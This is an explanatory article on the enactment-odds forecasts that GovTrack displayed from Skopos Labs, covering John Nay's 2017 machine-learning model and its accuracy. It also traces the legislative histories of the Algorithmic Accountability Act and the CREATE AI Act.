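# GovTrack and Skopos Labs: machine-learned odds of enactment for US federal AI bills

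## What were GovTrack's enactment odds, and who produced them?

GovTrack is a website that tracks the United States Congress and lists each bill's sponsor, text and progress. Joshua Tauberer, a software engineer, launched it in 2004. For some years it also showed a "prognosis" beside each bill, an estimate of the percent chance that the bill would become law. GovTrack computed the first estimates itself in 2012. From 2017 it showed estimates from Skopos Labs. A computer scientist and two law professors founded that company to forecast legislation with machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The estimates covered bills on every subject, including artificial intelligence (AI). GovTrack no longer publishes them.

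### How a bill becomes law, and how few do

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber normally refers it to one or more committees that specialize in its subject. A committee that approves the bill "reports" it to the full chamber, which may then vote on it. Both chambers must pass the same text before the bill can go to the president for signature. To move in both chambers at once, members often introduce matching bills, called companion bills, in the House and Senate. Each companion has its own number and history, and on GovTrack each had its own page and prognosis.

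S. 111, a small law from 2023, followed the usual route. It requires federal agencies to link each proposed rule to a 100-word summary in plain language. A senator introduced it on January 26, the Senate's homeland security committee reported it on May 16, the Senate passed it on June 22, the House passed it on July 17, and the president signed it on July 25. Urgent bills can move much faster. On September 30 of the same year, a member introduced a stopgap spending bill, both chambers passed it, and the president signed it, all without a committee report.

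Most bills never get out of committee. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, call committee consideration "one of the most precarious and least understood stages" in a bill's life. The chair largely decides which bills the committee considers, so a bill can stall without being rejected. Each numbered Congress lasts two years, and any bill not enacted by the last day dies, as GovTrack's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* explains. For the current Congress, the 119th, that day is January 3, 2027. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over.

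Official totals show how few bills become law. The following figures for the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) combine the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024), which covers the first year, with its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), which covers the second. They include joint resolutions because most can become law in the same way as a bill.

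| 118th Congress | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 10,458 | 5,744 | 16,202 |
| Joint resolutions introduced | 159 | 193 | 352 |
| Bills that a committee of the same chamber reported | 497 | 881 | 1,378 |
| Laws | 34 | 240 | 274 |

Committees reported about 8.5 percent of the bills, and about 1.7 percent of all bills and joint resolutions became law. The president vetoed only 13 measures over the two years, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

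The 118th Congress enacted unusually few laws. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, the 115th (2017–2018) enacted 443 laws, and the 119th had enacted 101 after its first 534 days, by June 2026. The R Street Institute's *How Do We Measure What Congress Has Accomplished?* reports that the share of bills that pass peaked at nearly 7 percent in the late 1980s and has lately been between 2 and 4 percent.

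The share of bills that become law is the base rate for judging any single bill's odds, and it depends on what counts as enactment. In May 2024 GovTrack said that about 7 percent of the bills and resolutions then before Congress would become law, four times the share in the official totals. Much of the difference probably comes from incorporation, where Congress enacts the text of one bill inside another and the original bill formally dies. Tauberer (2025), in *Congress’s productive 2025*, counted 196 bills enacted that year, compared with 61 by the usual method. The annual defense authorization act alone had absorbed 40 other bills. If the same ratio had held in the 118th Congress, the share of successful bills would have been about 5 percent instead of 1.7 percent. A prognosis of 3 percent is therefore well above average if incorporated bills are excluded, but below average if they are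 included.

### GovTrack's own prognosis, 2012

Tauberer started GovTrack as a hobby, and it has stayed small. According to GovTrack's *About Us*, his company Civic Impulse owns the site, funds it through advertising and crowdfunding, and employs a few part-time staff. The site still had about 10 million visitors in 2016. From 2005 until 2017 it also gave away its data on Congress in a form that other software could use, which later mattered for the forecasts.

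GovTrack's prognosis began as a way to help readers tell which of the thousands of pending bills deserve attention, since Congress will vote on few of them. GovTrack introduced the feature in its *Site news* on March 24, 2012, cautioning that "we can't predict the future" and promising instead to point out factors in a bill's favor. On April 8, Tauberer added numerical probabilities. He revised the calculation that December and published a methodology page in January 2013 so that researchers could replicate it. Durusau (2012), in *GovTrack Adds Probabilities to Bill Prognosis*, wrote that the analysis had many of the factors one would expect but could include more, and that he preferred to follow the money.

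The factors were mostly facts about people and committees. The list for one House bill counted four things in its favor:

- its sponsor chaired a committee that would consider it;
- the sponsor sat on such a committee and belonged to the majority party;
- a cosponsor was the committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party;
- at least a third of the cosponsors came from the minority.

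GovTrack lowered the bill's odds because it was introduced in the first year of the Congress and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Having cosponsors both inside and outside the majority party raised a bill's odds of getting through committee but lowered its odds on the floor. These were correlations in past data, and some are hard to interpret as causes.

The College Fix, a news site about higher education, reported GovTrack's odds for six bills from 2015 on sexual assault at universities. GovTrack gave separate odds for getting out of committee and for becoming law, which were 15 percent and 3 percent for the average bill. The Safe Campus Act, which had lost three of its five backers, had the highest odds of the six, at 9 percent and 2 percent. Its sponsors were Republicans, then the majority in the House, and sat on the committee in charge. A rival bill with 74 Democratic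 cosponsors had a 2 percent chance of getting out of committee and a zero percent chance of becoming law. A bipartisan bill with 41 Democratic and 33 Republican cosponsors got zero on both. The calculation evidently gave more weight to who backed a bill than to how many did. The zero scores were presumably small chances rounded down.

### PredictGov and the Skopos Labs scores

In 2017 GovTrack replaced its own estimates with those of PredictGov, the forecasting service of Skopos Labs. John Nay had started the company while he was a doctoral student in computational decision science at Vanderbilt University. His cofounders were J.B. Ruhl, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Oliver Goodenough, who directed the Center for Legal Innovation at Vermont Law School. Nay had already downloaded the data for his research, on bills going back to 1993, from GovTrack, according to The Living Library's *Artificial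 intelligence can predict which congressional bills will pass*.

Earlier forecasting work had mostly focused on whether a bill would survive committee or win a floor vote. Nay wanted to estimate the odds that a bill would become law, and to explain those odds. In an interview for the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017), he said that if the company gave a bill a 20 percent chance, it would also name the factors that raised or lowered the figure. Reading bills in bulk, he was surprised by how often members reintroduce the same content in one Congress after another. He conceded in the same interview that people who worked on legislation in Washington were skeptical of the predictions, though less skeptical of the software's ability to sort and group large amounts of text.

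The partnership was running by April 7, 2017. Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?*, published that day, describes the "prognosis" line that GovTrack had added to its overview of each bill. GovTrack showed the score with a short summary and a link to PredictGov, where readers could see the main factors behind the score and how similar bills had fared. More detailed analysis required a subscription. The calculation used the bill's text and hundreds of other variables, including its sponsor, its amendments and economic trends.

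PredictGov recalculated every score each day, so a percentage on a GovTrack page was the estimate for that date. It could change after the bill was amended or political conditions shifted. A score quoted without its date is therefore incomplete, especially for a bill that stayed before Congress for two years.

Skopos Labs got its first wide publicity from a health care bill. Republican leaders introduced the American Health Care Act, H.R. 1628, on March 20, 2017, to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, the Obama-era health insurance law. PredictGov put the bill's chances at 15 percent, and the score had not changed by March 24, when the leaders canceled the House vote and withdrew the bill. Vanderbilt University's *Recent Ph.D.’s AI platform weighed 100s of variables* presents the episode as a success for the method. In its other article, the university went further and wrote that PredictGov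 "foresaw" the withdrawal.

The health care bill's failure is weak evidence that PredictGov's score of 15 percent was accurate. The score was a forecast of enactment, and the bill's fate was not settled in March. The House brought it back and passed it on May 4, and it failed only when the Senate voted down its own version in July. If the scores were accurate, about 85 in 100 bills with a score of 15 percent would fail to become law, but this bill's failure was also consistent with a score of 2 percent or 40 percent. PredictGov had also, in effect, rated the bill as a much better prospect than most. Vanderbilt University reported that at most 6 percent of bills become law, and that only bills with little or no controversy scored much above 40 percent.

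Tauberer valued the scores as unbiased information at a time when many more people were looking up bills. More than a million people visited GovTrack in January 2017. Ruhl expected lobbyists, companies and advocacy groups to use the scores when deciding where to focus their effort. GovTrack's readers saw the basic score for free, and the most likely paying customers were organizations with money at stake in particular bills.

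### Westlaw Edge, and the end of the display

In February 2020 Thomson Reuters added a tool called Legislative Insights, which used technology from Skopos Labs, to its legal research service, Westlaw Edge. The ABA Journal's *New feature in Westlaw Edge predicts legislative outcomes* reported that the tool used more than 250 factors to give each bill a "Probability of Enactment" and marked the industries the bill would affect. Lawyers who used Westlaw Edge could now buy the kind of estimate that GovTrack had been showing to the public.

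Thomson Reuters was both a major investor in Skopos Labs and its customer. Legal Tech Monitor's writer, who had not seen the tool in advance, repeated the company's own example that an environmental bill's odds might depend on whether its text said "climate change" or "global warming." The rival publisher LexisNexis already had a forecasting tool in its State Net service, though apparently without the industry labels. By this time Skopos Labs had moved to New York and described its business as predicting how policy affects companies and markets, which is much broader than estimating a bill's odds.

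The date when GovTrack stopped showing the scores is harder to establish. In its timeline, GovTrack writes only that it published them "for some years," without giving an end date or a reason. None of the headlines in its site news up to January 2025 announces the change. GovTrack's *About the Data*, in the version for the 118th Congress, lists the sources of the site's votes, bill texts, summaries and maps, but does not include Skopos Labs. This suggests that the scores were gone by January 2025 at the latest, although the list may never have been complete. By April 2025, GovTrack was writing about the scores in the past tense.

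GovTrack therefore stopped displaying the odds after April 2017, most likely before January 2025, having shown them for long enough to count as "some years." Because this interval is so wide, it is unclear whether the more recent AI bills received scores. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a shared national resource for AI research, in July 2023, and GovTrack may already have dropped the scores by then.

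## How did the model turn a bill into a probability, and how accurate was it?

The best public guide to the Skopos Labs scores is a paper by the company's cofounder John Nay, which appeared a month after GovTrack began showing them. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) described a forecasting model and tested it on 14 years of bills. That model was the forerunner of the commercial one, and the two may have differed considerably. The published model used a bill's text and 13 other facts about it. Thomson Reuters (2020), announcing its own version, wrote that the commercial model's hundreds of variables could include gross domestic product and natural disasters. Skopos Labs kept the commercial model's method proprietary.

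### Scoring the text

Nay used the House and Senate bills introduced from 1993 to 2015, leaving out resolutions. If Congress enacted a bill's text inside another bill, the original counted as a failure.

The model first turned words into lists of numbers, called word vectors, using a 2013 technique named word2vec. Word2vec trains a small neural network to predict a word from the words on either side of it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely next time. As a result, words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers.

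Nay trained one language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. He then measured how probable each sentence of a new bill was under each model. Taddy (2015) introduced this approach in *Document Classification by Inversion of Distributed Language Representations* and used it to sort Yelp reviews by star rating.

The next step combined the two measurements with the base rate, using Bayes' rule:

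P(enacted | sentence) = πE / (πE + (1 − π)F)

Here E and F are the sentence's probabilities under the "enacted" and "failed" models. The prior, π, is the chance of enactment before considering the text. Nay set it to the share of bills from the same chamber that had become law across all earlier Congresses. The bill's text score was the average of its sentences' results.

Suppose an invented bill has two sentences and a prior of 4 percent. The first sentence is three times as likely under the "enacted" model as under the "failed" one, so its result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.96), or 11.1 percent. The second is half as likely under the "enacted" model, so its result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.96), or 2.0 percent. The bill's text score is the average, 6.6 percent.

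Averaging keeps a bill from getting an extreme score just because it is long. Ten sentences like the first would still give 11.1 percent. If the model instead treated them as independent pieces of evidence and multiplied their ratios together, the result would be above 99.9 percent.

In Taddy's test of sorting 23,000 reviews into positive and negative, the method got 9.9 percent wrong, while a simpler method that counted words and short phrases got 8.4 percent wrong. Nay chose the less accurate method partly because it shows which sentences raise or lower a bill's score, and because it let him compare the vocabulary of enacted and failed bills.

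### Adding the sponsor, the committee and the calendar

Nay then added facts about each bill's circumstances. He started from the list that Yano and colleagues had used to predict which bills would survive committee, and settled on these 13:

| Type | Facts about the bill |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Region of the country; terms served in Congress; share of the chamber's seats held by the sponsor's party |
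| Sponsor's committee role | Average time on the bill's committees; leadership post on any of them; whether the sponsor is a majority member of the first committee listed; whether the sponsor is a minority member of it |
| Support | Number of cosponsors |
| Origin and timing | House or Senate; month of introduction; first or second year of the Congress |
| Content | Main subject; length of the text |

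These facts went into three standard prediction methods, along with separate scores for the bill's full text and its title. The first, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The second, a random forest, builds many decision trees on random samples of past bills and combines their predictions. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill has more than ten cosponsors. The third, a gradient boosted machine, builds its trees in sequence so that each one corrects errors of the earlier ones. Trees can account for a fact mattering more in some circumstances than in others, while a plain regression does so only if the analyst specifies the combination.

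In a step known as stacking, a final regression combined the three forecasts into a single probability for each bill. To set each method's weight, Nay repeatedly set aside part of the training data, trained the methods on the rest, and had them predict the bills set aside.

### Testing the forecasts

Nay tested the model on one Congress at a time, training it only on earlier ones. He began with the 107th Congress (2001–2003), then added its bills to the training data and predicted the 108th, and so on through the 113th (2013–2015). The seven tests covered 68,863 bills, of which 2,513, or 3.6 percent, became law.

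Because so few bills become law, the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model. A forecaster who predicts that every bill will fail is right about 96 percent of the time and never identifies a law. In the data for a student project at the Erdős Institute (2024), only 64 of the 15,366 bills in the 118th Congress had become law by June 1, 2024, so predicting failure every time was 99.6 percent accurate. FiscalNote, a competitor of Skopos Labs, nonetheless claimed over 95 percent accuracy on bills in Congress and state legislatures, according to a report carried by the NYU Center for Data Science, although always predicting failure would do as well for Congress alone.

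Nay used three measures that take the probabilities into account:

- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means enacted and 0 means failed. A forecast of 10 percent costs 0.01 if the bill fails and 0.81 if it becomes law. Lower scores are better.
- The log score, or log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 10 percent forecast costs 0.11 if the bill fails and 2.30 if it becomes law. Lower is again better, and the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.
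- The AUC, short for "area under the curve," is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its percentages are too high.

He also ran the test twice. The at-introduction forecasts used each bill's earliest text and the facts available then. The latest-version forecasts used the most recent text, with an updated cosponsor count, text length and year. For comparison, a base-rate forecast used the past enactment rate of each bill's chamber as its probability.

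| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| At introduction: text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| At introduction: other facts only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| At introduction: combined | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| Latest version: text only | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| Latest version: other facts only | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| Latest version: combined | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

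At introduction, the combined model ranked bills well, but its probabilities were only modestly more accurate than the base rate, with a Brier score about 17 percent lower. Most of that gain came from the facts about sponsor, committee and timing. A model using only the text had the same Brier score as the base rate to three decimal places, and adding the text to the other facts raised the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.85.

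With the latest versions, the combined model cut the Brier score by 40 percent. The median forecast was 71 percent for bills that became law and 1 percent for bills that failed. The average forecast was 5 percent, close to the 4 percent of bills that became law. This is only a weak check on calibration, because the average can be right even if bills with a forecast of 20 percent become law much more or less often than that.

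News coverage used the more flattering result. According to The Living Library, Nay's program did about 65 percent better than guessing that a bill would fail. That figure matches how much the latest-version AUC of 0.96 exceeds the base-rate AUC of 0.58. The same calculation for the forecasts made at introduction gives 47 percent.

### Why the latest text makes forecasting easier

The latest-version result is hard to interpret because a newer text usually exists only if a bill has advanced. Nay reported that 87 percent of the bills had no version after the introduced one because they had gone no further. A bill normally gets a new official version when a committee reports it or a chamber passes it, so the other 13 percent must include nearly all the bills that became law.

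A rough calculation shows how much this one fact could contribute. If every enacted bill had a newer version, then about 10 percent of the failed bills had one too. A forecaster who asked only whether a newer version existed would rank each enacted bill above 90 percent of the failed ones and level with the rest, for an AUC of about 0.95, almost the same as the combined model's 0.96. If the forecaster gave every bill with a newer version a 28 percent chance, the share of them that became law, and gave all others zero, the Brier score would be about 0.026. The combined model scored a better 0.021, but roughly two-thirds of its improvement over the base rate could have come from knowing which bills had newer versions.

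Nay did not directly include a bill's progress in the model's data, but the data contained clues to it. Official texts carry different headings and standard phrases at different stages, and Nay removed little beyond formatting and capital letters. With newer versions of the bills, the text-only AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.93, far more than the AUC for the other facts. Nay noted that a text dated in the second year of a Congress could signal that members were updating the bill, which raised its forecast.

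His two best-known examples show how much a forecast can depend on the version of the bill. The model gave the Affordable Care Act a 23 percent chance of enactment based on its first text and 60 percent based on its latest, but the first text was a short bill on housing taxes for service members, which the Senate later replaced. The odds for the 2009 economic stimulus bill rose only from 52 to 55 percent. The base rate for both was 5 percent. The model also gave 96 percent of 296 failed bills to amend or repeal the Affordable Care Act lower odds than the base rate.

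PredictGov's daily updates accounted for amendments, so a GovTrack score was a forecast based on the bill's latest version as of that day. For a new bill, this was the same as a forecast made at introduction. For a bill that had passed one chamber, the score could reflect that progress but not the final text, which Nay's test used. The accuracy of a score partway through a Congress was therefore probably between Nay's two results.

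The at-introduction result is the better guide for the many bills that never leave committee. But none of the 13 facts measures how long a bill has gone without action, so the published model would have given an idle bill much the same odds a month before the end of a Congress as on the day it was introduced. By then, the bill's real chances would have almost vanished. Skopos Labs may have fixed this in the commercial version.

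### What raised or lowered the odds

To find out which facts mattered most in the model's forecasts, Nay calculated how closely each fact tracked the forecasts for 55,695 earlier bills, after allowing for all the others. The results describe the model's behavior, and they apply to Congress only as far as the model was right about it.

At introduction, the bill's text and the size of the sponsor's party in the chamber had similarly strong positive effects on the odds of enactment. Bills from majority-party sponsors had much higher odds, and a sponsor's years in Congress also helped. When the model used the latest version of each bill, the full text mattered most by far. Among subjects, taxation and foreign trade lowered the odds most. Nay pointed out that tax bills are especially likely to be folded into other bills, so some that counted as failures became law that way.

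Some effects changed direction depending on the comparison. House bills became law more often than Senate bills (4.3 percent against 2.5 percent), but starting in the House lowered a bill's odds once the model controlled for other factors. A long text lowered the odds at introduction but raised them in forecasts based on a bill's latest version. This is probably because bills often grow as they advance, so a long final text is partly a sign of progress.

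Nay also looked for words that distinguished enacted bills from failed ones on the same topic. For climate change bills in the House, "impacts" and "effects" were linked to enactment, while "warming" and "temperature" were linked to failure. For technology patents, the words linked to failure included "software" in the House and "computational" in the Senate. These lists came from bills on all subjects, and a word could appear on a list even if Congress had never enacted a bill on the topic.

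Nay warned that the effects "are not causal" and that estimates for closely related facts might be biased. A sponsor who replaced "warming" with "impacts" would have no reason to expect better odds, because the words may only reflect who writes such bills and what else they contain. Nay was less careful when promoting the product in an interview with the Centre for Public Impact three months after the paper came out. He said that the analysis behind a forecast lets you set out what policymakers "should or shouldn't do" to make enactment more likely, a use the paper does not support.

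### Has anyone checked the Skopos Labs scores?

Nobody appears to have independently tested the scores that GovTrack or Westlaw Edge displayed. Thomson Reuters gave no accuracy figure when it launched its tool. Nay's test ended with the 113th Congress, more than two years before the scores appeared on GovTrack, so it did not cover any forecast that the public saw. A proper test would need to compare a large set of dated scores with what happened to the bills.

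A later paper, *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), forecast whether bills in state legislatures would reach a floor vote and found that the most useful facts varied widely from state to state. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tested whether large language models could predict which policies would pass. The models did better than a forecast based on the jurisdiction's usual passage rate only when the researchers supplied earlier events with their dates. This fits Nay's finding that forecasts improve sharply once a bill has a history.

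The closest comparison is 535.fyi, a forecasting website for Congress. According to its *Track record* (2026), the site multiplies three probabilities: that a bill reaches a floor vote, that it passes, and that it survives the other chamber and the president. In tests on five Congresses from 2015 to 2024, the site's model trained only on earlier Congresses, and its odds of enactment were 9 to 13 percent better than the base rate. Nay's at-introduction test showed a larger improvement, 17 percent, but the two projects covered different Congresses and made their forecasts at different points in a bill's life. As of June 2026, the site had just begun scoring its live forecasts, and none had been resolved.

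## What odds did the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the CREATE AI Act get, and what happened to them?

Neither the Algorithmic Accountability Act nor the CREATE AI Act has become law, and no Skopos Labs odds have been found for either. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make companies assess how their automated decision systems affect consumers. The CREATE AI Act would give AI researchers shared access to computing power and data. Since 2019, members of Congress have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in four Congresses and the CREATE AI Act in two, with House and Senate versions each time, for a total of twelve bills.

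In the table below, "none found" marks bills for which no score turned up in a dated copy of a GovTrack page or a published quotation. GovTrack may well have shown one, and a web archive or law review footnote may still contain it. "Not scored" marks bills introduced after GovTrack had probably stopped showing scores. Westlaw Edge subscribers may have seen odds even for those bills.

| Bill | Score and date | Last recorded action | Outcome |
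|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic Accountability Act** | | | |
| H.R. 2231 (2019) | None found | Sent to House subcommittee, April 11, 2019 | Died January 2021 |
| S. 1108 (2019) | None found | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, April 10, 2019 | Died January 2021 |
| H.R. 6580 (2022) | None found | Sent to House subcommittee, 2022 | Died January 2023 |
| S. 3572 (2022) | None found | Introduced, February 2022 | Died January 2023 |
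| H.R. 5628 (2023) | None found | Sent to House subcommittee, September 22, 2023 | Died January 2025 |
| S. 2892 (2023) | None found | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 21, 2023 | Died January 2025 |
| S. 2164 (2025) | Not scored | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, June 25, 2025 | Pending |
| H.R. 5511 (2025) | Not scored | Sent to House Energy and Commerce Committee, September 19, 2025 | Pending |
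| **CREATE AI Act** | | | |
| H.R. 5077 (2023) | None found | House Science Committee approved it, September 11, 2024 | Died January 2025 |
| S. 2714 (2023) | None found | Placed on Senate calendar, December 17, 2024 | Died January 2025 |
| H.R. 2385 (2025) | Not scored | House Science Committee approved it, June 25, 2026 | Pending |
| S. 4441 (2026) | Not scored | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, April 29, 2026 | Pending |

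Congress can still enact the four pending bills until January 3, 2027, so they have not failed. Their latest records date from around the start of September 2026, and there is no sign of a floor vote since then.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The act would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to require impact assessments from companies that use algorithms to make important decisions about people. NC JOLT's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation* (2022) lists the 2022 version's requirements. A large lender that used software to judge loan applications, for example, would have to document the software's data and test its performance before and after using it. It would also have to assess how far applicants could contest a decision, and look for likely harms and ways to reduce them. The lender would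 send the FTC a summary each year, and the FTC would publish part of what it received in a searchable database. To handle the work, the FTC would get a new Bureau of Technology with a chief technologist and 50 experts.

Three Democrats, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. Clarke's House bill drew 31 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). It was referred to a consumer protection subcommittee the day after it was introduced and did not advance further. Wyden and Booker were the Senate bill's only sponsors, and it died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019).

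Democrats controlled the House at the time, but Republicans held the Senate and the White House. MIT Technology Review judged that this made the bill less likely to pass, and contrasted the bill with proposals on disinformation and manipulative data collection, which had support in both parties. It also said that only a handful of members of Congress understood machine learning well enough to regulate it with care. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that such ideas were still "kind of niche" but would move toward the center as more members learned about them and signed on.

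So far that has not happened. Counting Clarke, the House bill had 32 sponsors in 2019, 40 in 2022, 16 in the 2023 version as of May 2024, and 31 in the 2025 version. None of them is known to be a Republican.

New (2019) argued in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the act held algorithms to a different standard from human decision-makers and misunderstood how companies develop software. He also objected that it covered only large firms, when small ones could do just as much harm. Whether these arguments changed the mind of any member of Congress is unknown.

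Party control cannot explain why Clarke's bill stopped at the consumer protection subcommittee in 2022, because Democrats then held the House, the presidency and, with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, the Senate. The Lobby News' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) counts 39 cosponsors, the most the bill has had. It lists 29 of the 40 sponsors as Democrats and none as Republicans, and gives no party for the other 11.

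One possible reason is that House members had a bigger bill to work on. In June 2022 they introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy bill with a section on how businesses design and use algorithms. DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, reported that several key members supported it. Nothing indicates that the algorithm section came from Clarke's bill, so the privacy bill was probably a competitor rather than a way to pass her text. It did not become law either. There is no known attempt to attach the Algorithmic Accountability Act itself to another bill.

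The sponsors reintroduced the bill in September 2023, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stressed that the new version would also apply to generative AI. Republicans controlled the House by then. The House bill's last action was again its referral to a subcommittee, according to LegiList's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). Democrats still controlled the Senate, but its Commerce Committee did not advance the companion bill.

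Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. Wyden introduced his bill in June with seven Democratic cosponsors. Clarke introduced hers in September with 19, and the number later grew to 30. Her bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), and his was still in the Senate Commerce Committee a few days later.

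### The CREATE AI Act

CREATE stands for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with." The act would put into law a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, to give researchers, teachers and students access to computers, data sets, models and software they could not otherwise afford. According to PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act*, the 2026 Senate version would also open the NAIRR to some small businesses and nonprofits and set rules on eligibility, security and fees.

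The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the resource in 2024, which Axios (2024) reported would run for two years. Without a law, the resource's future depends on agencies and annual budgets.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the current House bill, defends the idea on grounds that appeal to both parties. He fears that as computing costs rise, advanced research will happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The act would not require those companies to do anything comparable to an impact assessment. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists a technology trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, among the endorsers.

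Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the first Senate version of the CREATE AI Act on July 27, 2023, with two Republican cosponsors and one Democrat. Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, introduced the House version the next day. It eventually had 69 sponsors, according to Plural's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), including Republicans such as Thomas Kean and Scott Franklin.

The Senate and House versions of the CREATE AI Act both passed committee a year after their introduction. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the other by voice vote on September 11. Axios then described the act as ready for floor action in both chambers.

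A bill approved in committee goes on the chamber's calendar only after the committee formally reports it. The Senate committee reported its bill only on December 17, 17 days before the Congress ended, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2023). The last action that LegiList (2023) records for the House bill is the September vote. Neither chamber voted on the act, and no available account names an opponent or gives the leaders' reasons. The late start is the most likely explanation, because leaders had little time left and many other bills waiting.

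Obernolte reintroduced the CREATE AI Act on March 26, 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democrats and nine Republicans as sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, 15 months after its introduction, with only small changes. One amendment was largely technical, and another, from the Democrat Valerie Foushee, concerned whether the resource's parts would work together.

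At the same meeting, this committee approved three other AI bills, on education, school literacy programs and workforce training. Their titles match bills it had already approved in September 2024, so getting its approval has not been the main difficulty.

Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Senate companion much later, on April 29, 2026, with Heinrich, Booker and the Republican Mike Rounds (U.S. Congress, *S. 4441*, 2026). The bill was still awaiting committee action in early September.

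Obernolte is also trying to pass the research resource as part of broad AI legislation, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which he has drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call, it would combine the resource with safety provisions for the most advanced models, a permanent federal center for AI standards, and a ban on many state AI laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the ban would last three years. The version dated June 2 was a discussion draft without a bill number.

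The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the CREATE AI Act would amend, became law that way, as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). But the draft ties a program that no committee member voted against to the much more contentious question of whether states may regulate AI. Even if the draft passed, H.R. 2385 would still count as a failure under Nay's test.

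The wider mood in Congress has not helped either act. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September 2026 to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

### Which act would the published model have favored?

Even without scores, Nay's published model gives some idea of which act would have rated better. The clearest political difference between the two is that only the CREATE AI Act has Republican sponsors. Many of the same Democrats have backed both, including Booker and Heinrich in the Senate and Foushee, Sara Jacobs and Christopher Deluzio in the House. But the 13 facts the model uses don't include the party of a bill's cosponsors. GovTrack's 2012 calculation included the cosponsors' parties, and the commercial Skopos Labs model may have done so too.

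The next table compares the acts on two facts that the published model did use.

| Version | Algorithmic Accountability Act | CREATE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| House, 2023 | Minority-party sponsor, 15 cosponsors | Minority-party sponsor, 68 cosponsors |
| Senate, 2023 | Majority-party sponsor, at least 5 cosponsors | Majority-party sponsor, 3 cosponsors |
| House, 2025 | Minority-party sponsor, 30 cosponsors | Majority-party sponsor, 34 cosponsors |
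| Senate, 2025 and 2026 | Minority-party sponsor, at least 7 cosponsors | Majority-party sponsor, 5 cosponsors |

Democrats sponsored all four bills in 2023, so the sponsor's party gave neither act an advantage. If more cosponsors mean better odds, the CREATE AI Act was well ahead in the House but slightly behind in the Senate. The Senate comparison is more telling because both bills went to the same committee in the same Congress. The committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which had fewer cosponsors but was the only one of the two with Republican cosponsors.

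Obernolte's party gives the CREATE AI Act a clear advantage in the current Congress. He also belongs to the majority on the committee that handled his bill, which GovTrack's 2012 method counted as an advantage. Longer service in Congress raised a bill's odds in Nay's model, and this favors the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Clarke entered the House in 2007 and Obernolte in 2021, while Wyden has been a senator since 1996 and Young since 2017.

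Clarke's 2019 bill might have looked like a fairly good prospect because she belonged to the House majority, sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee and had 31 cosponsors. The 13 facts covered only the sponsor's own chamber, so they left out the Republican Senate and president, which MIT Technology Review had pointed out as obstacles. The commercial model may have handled this better, since its political variables could include the make-up of Congress and the assigned committee, according to Above the Law's *Westlaw Uses AI To Prove Legislatures Are Entirely Predictable* (2020). The choice of committee could also have hurt Clarke's bill, because GovTrack's 2012 method had lowered the odds of bills sent to Energy and Commerce.

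The wording of the two acts may have mattered more than any of this, because text had one of the strongest effects in Nay's model. Judging the effect of the wording on these bills would require running the model on them.

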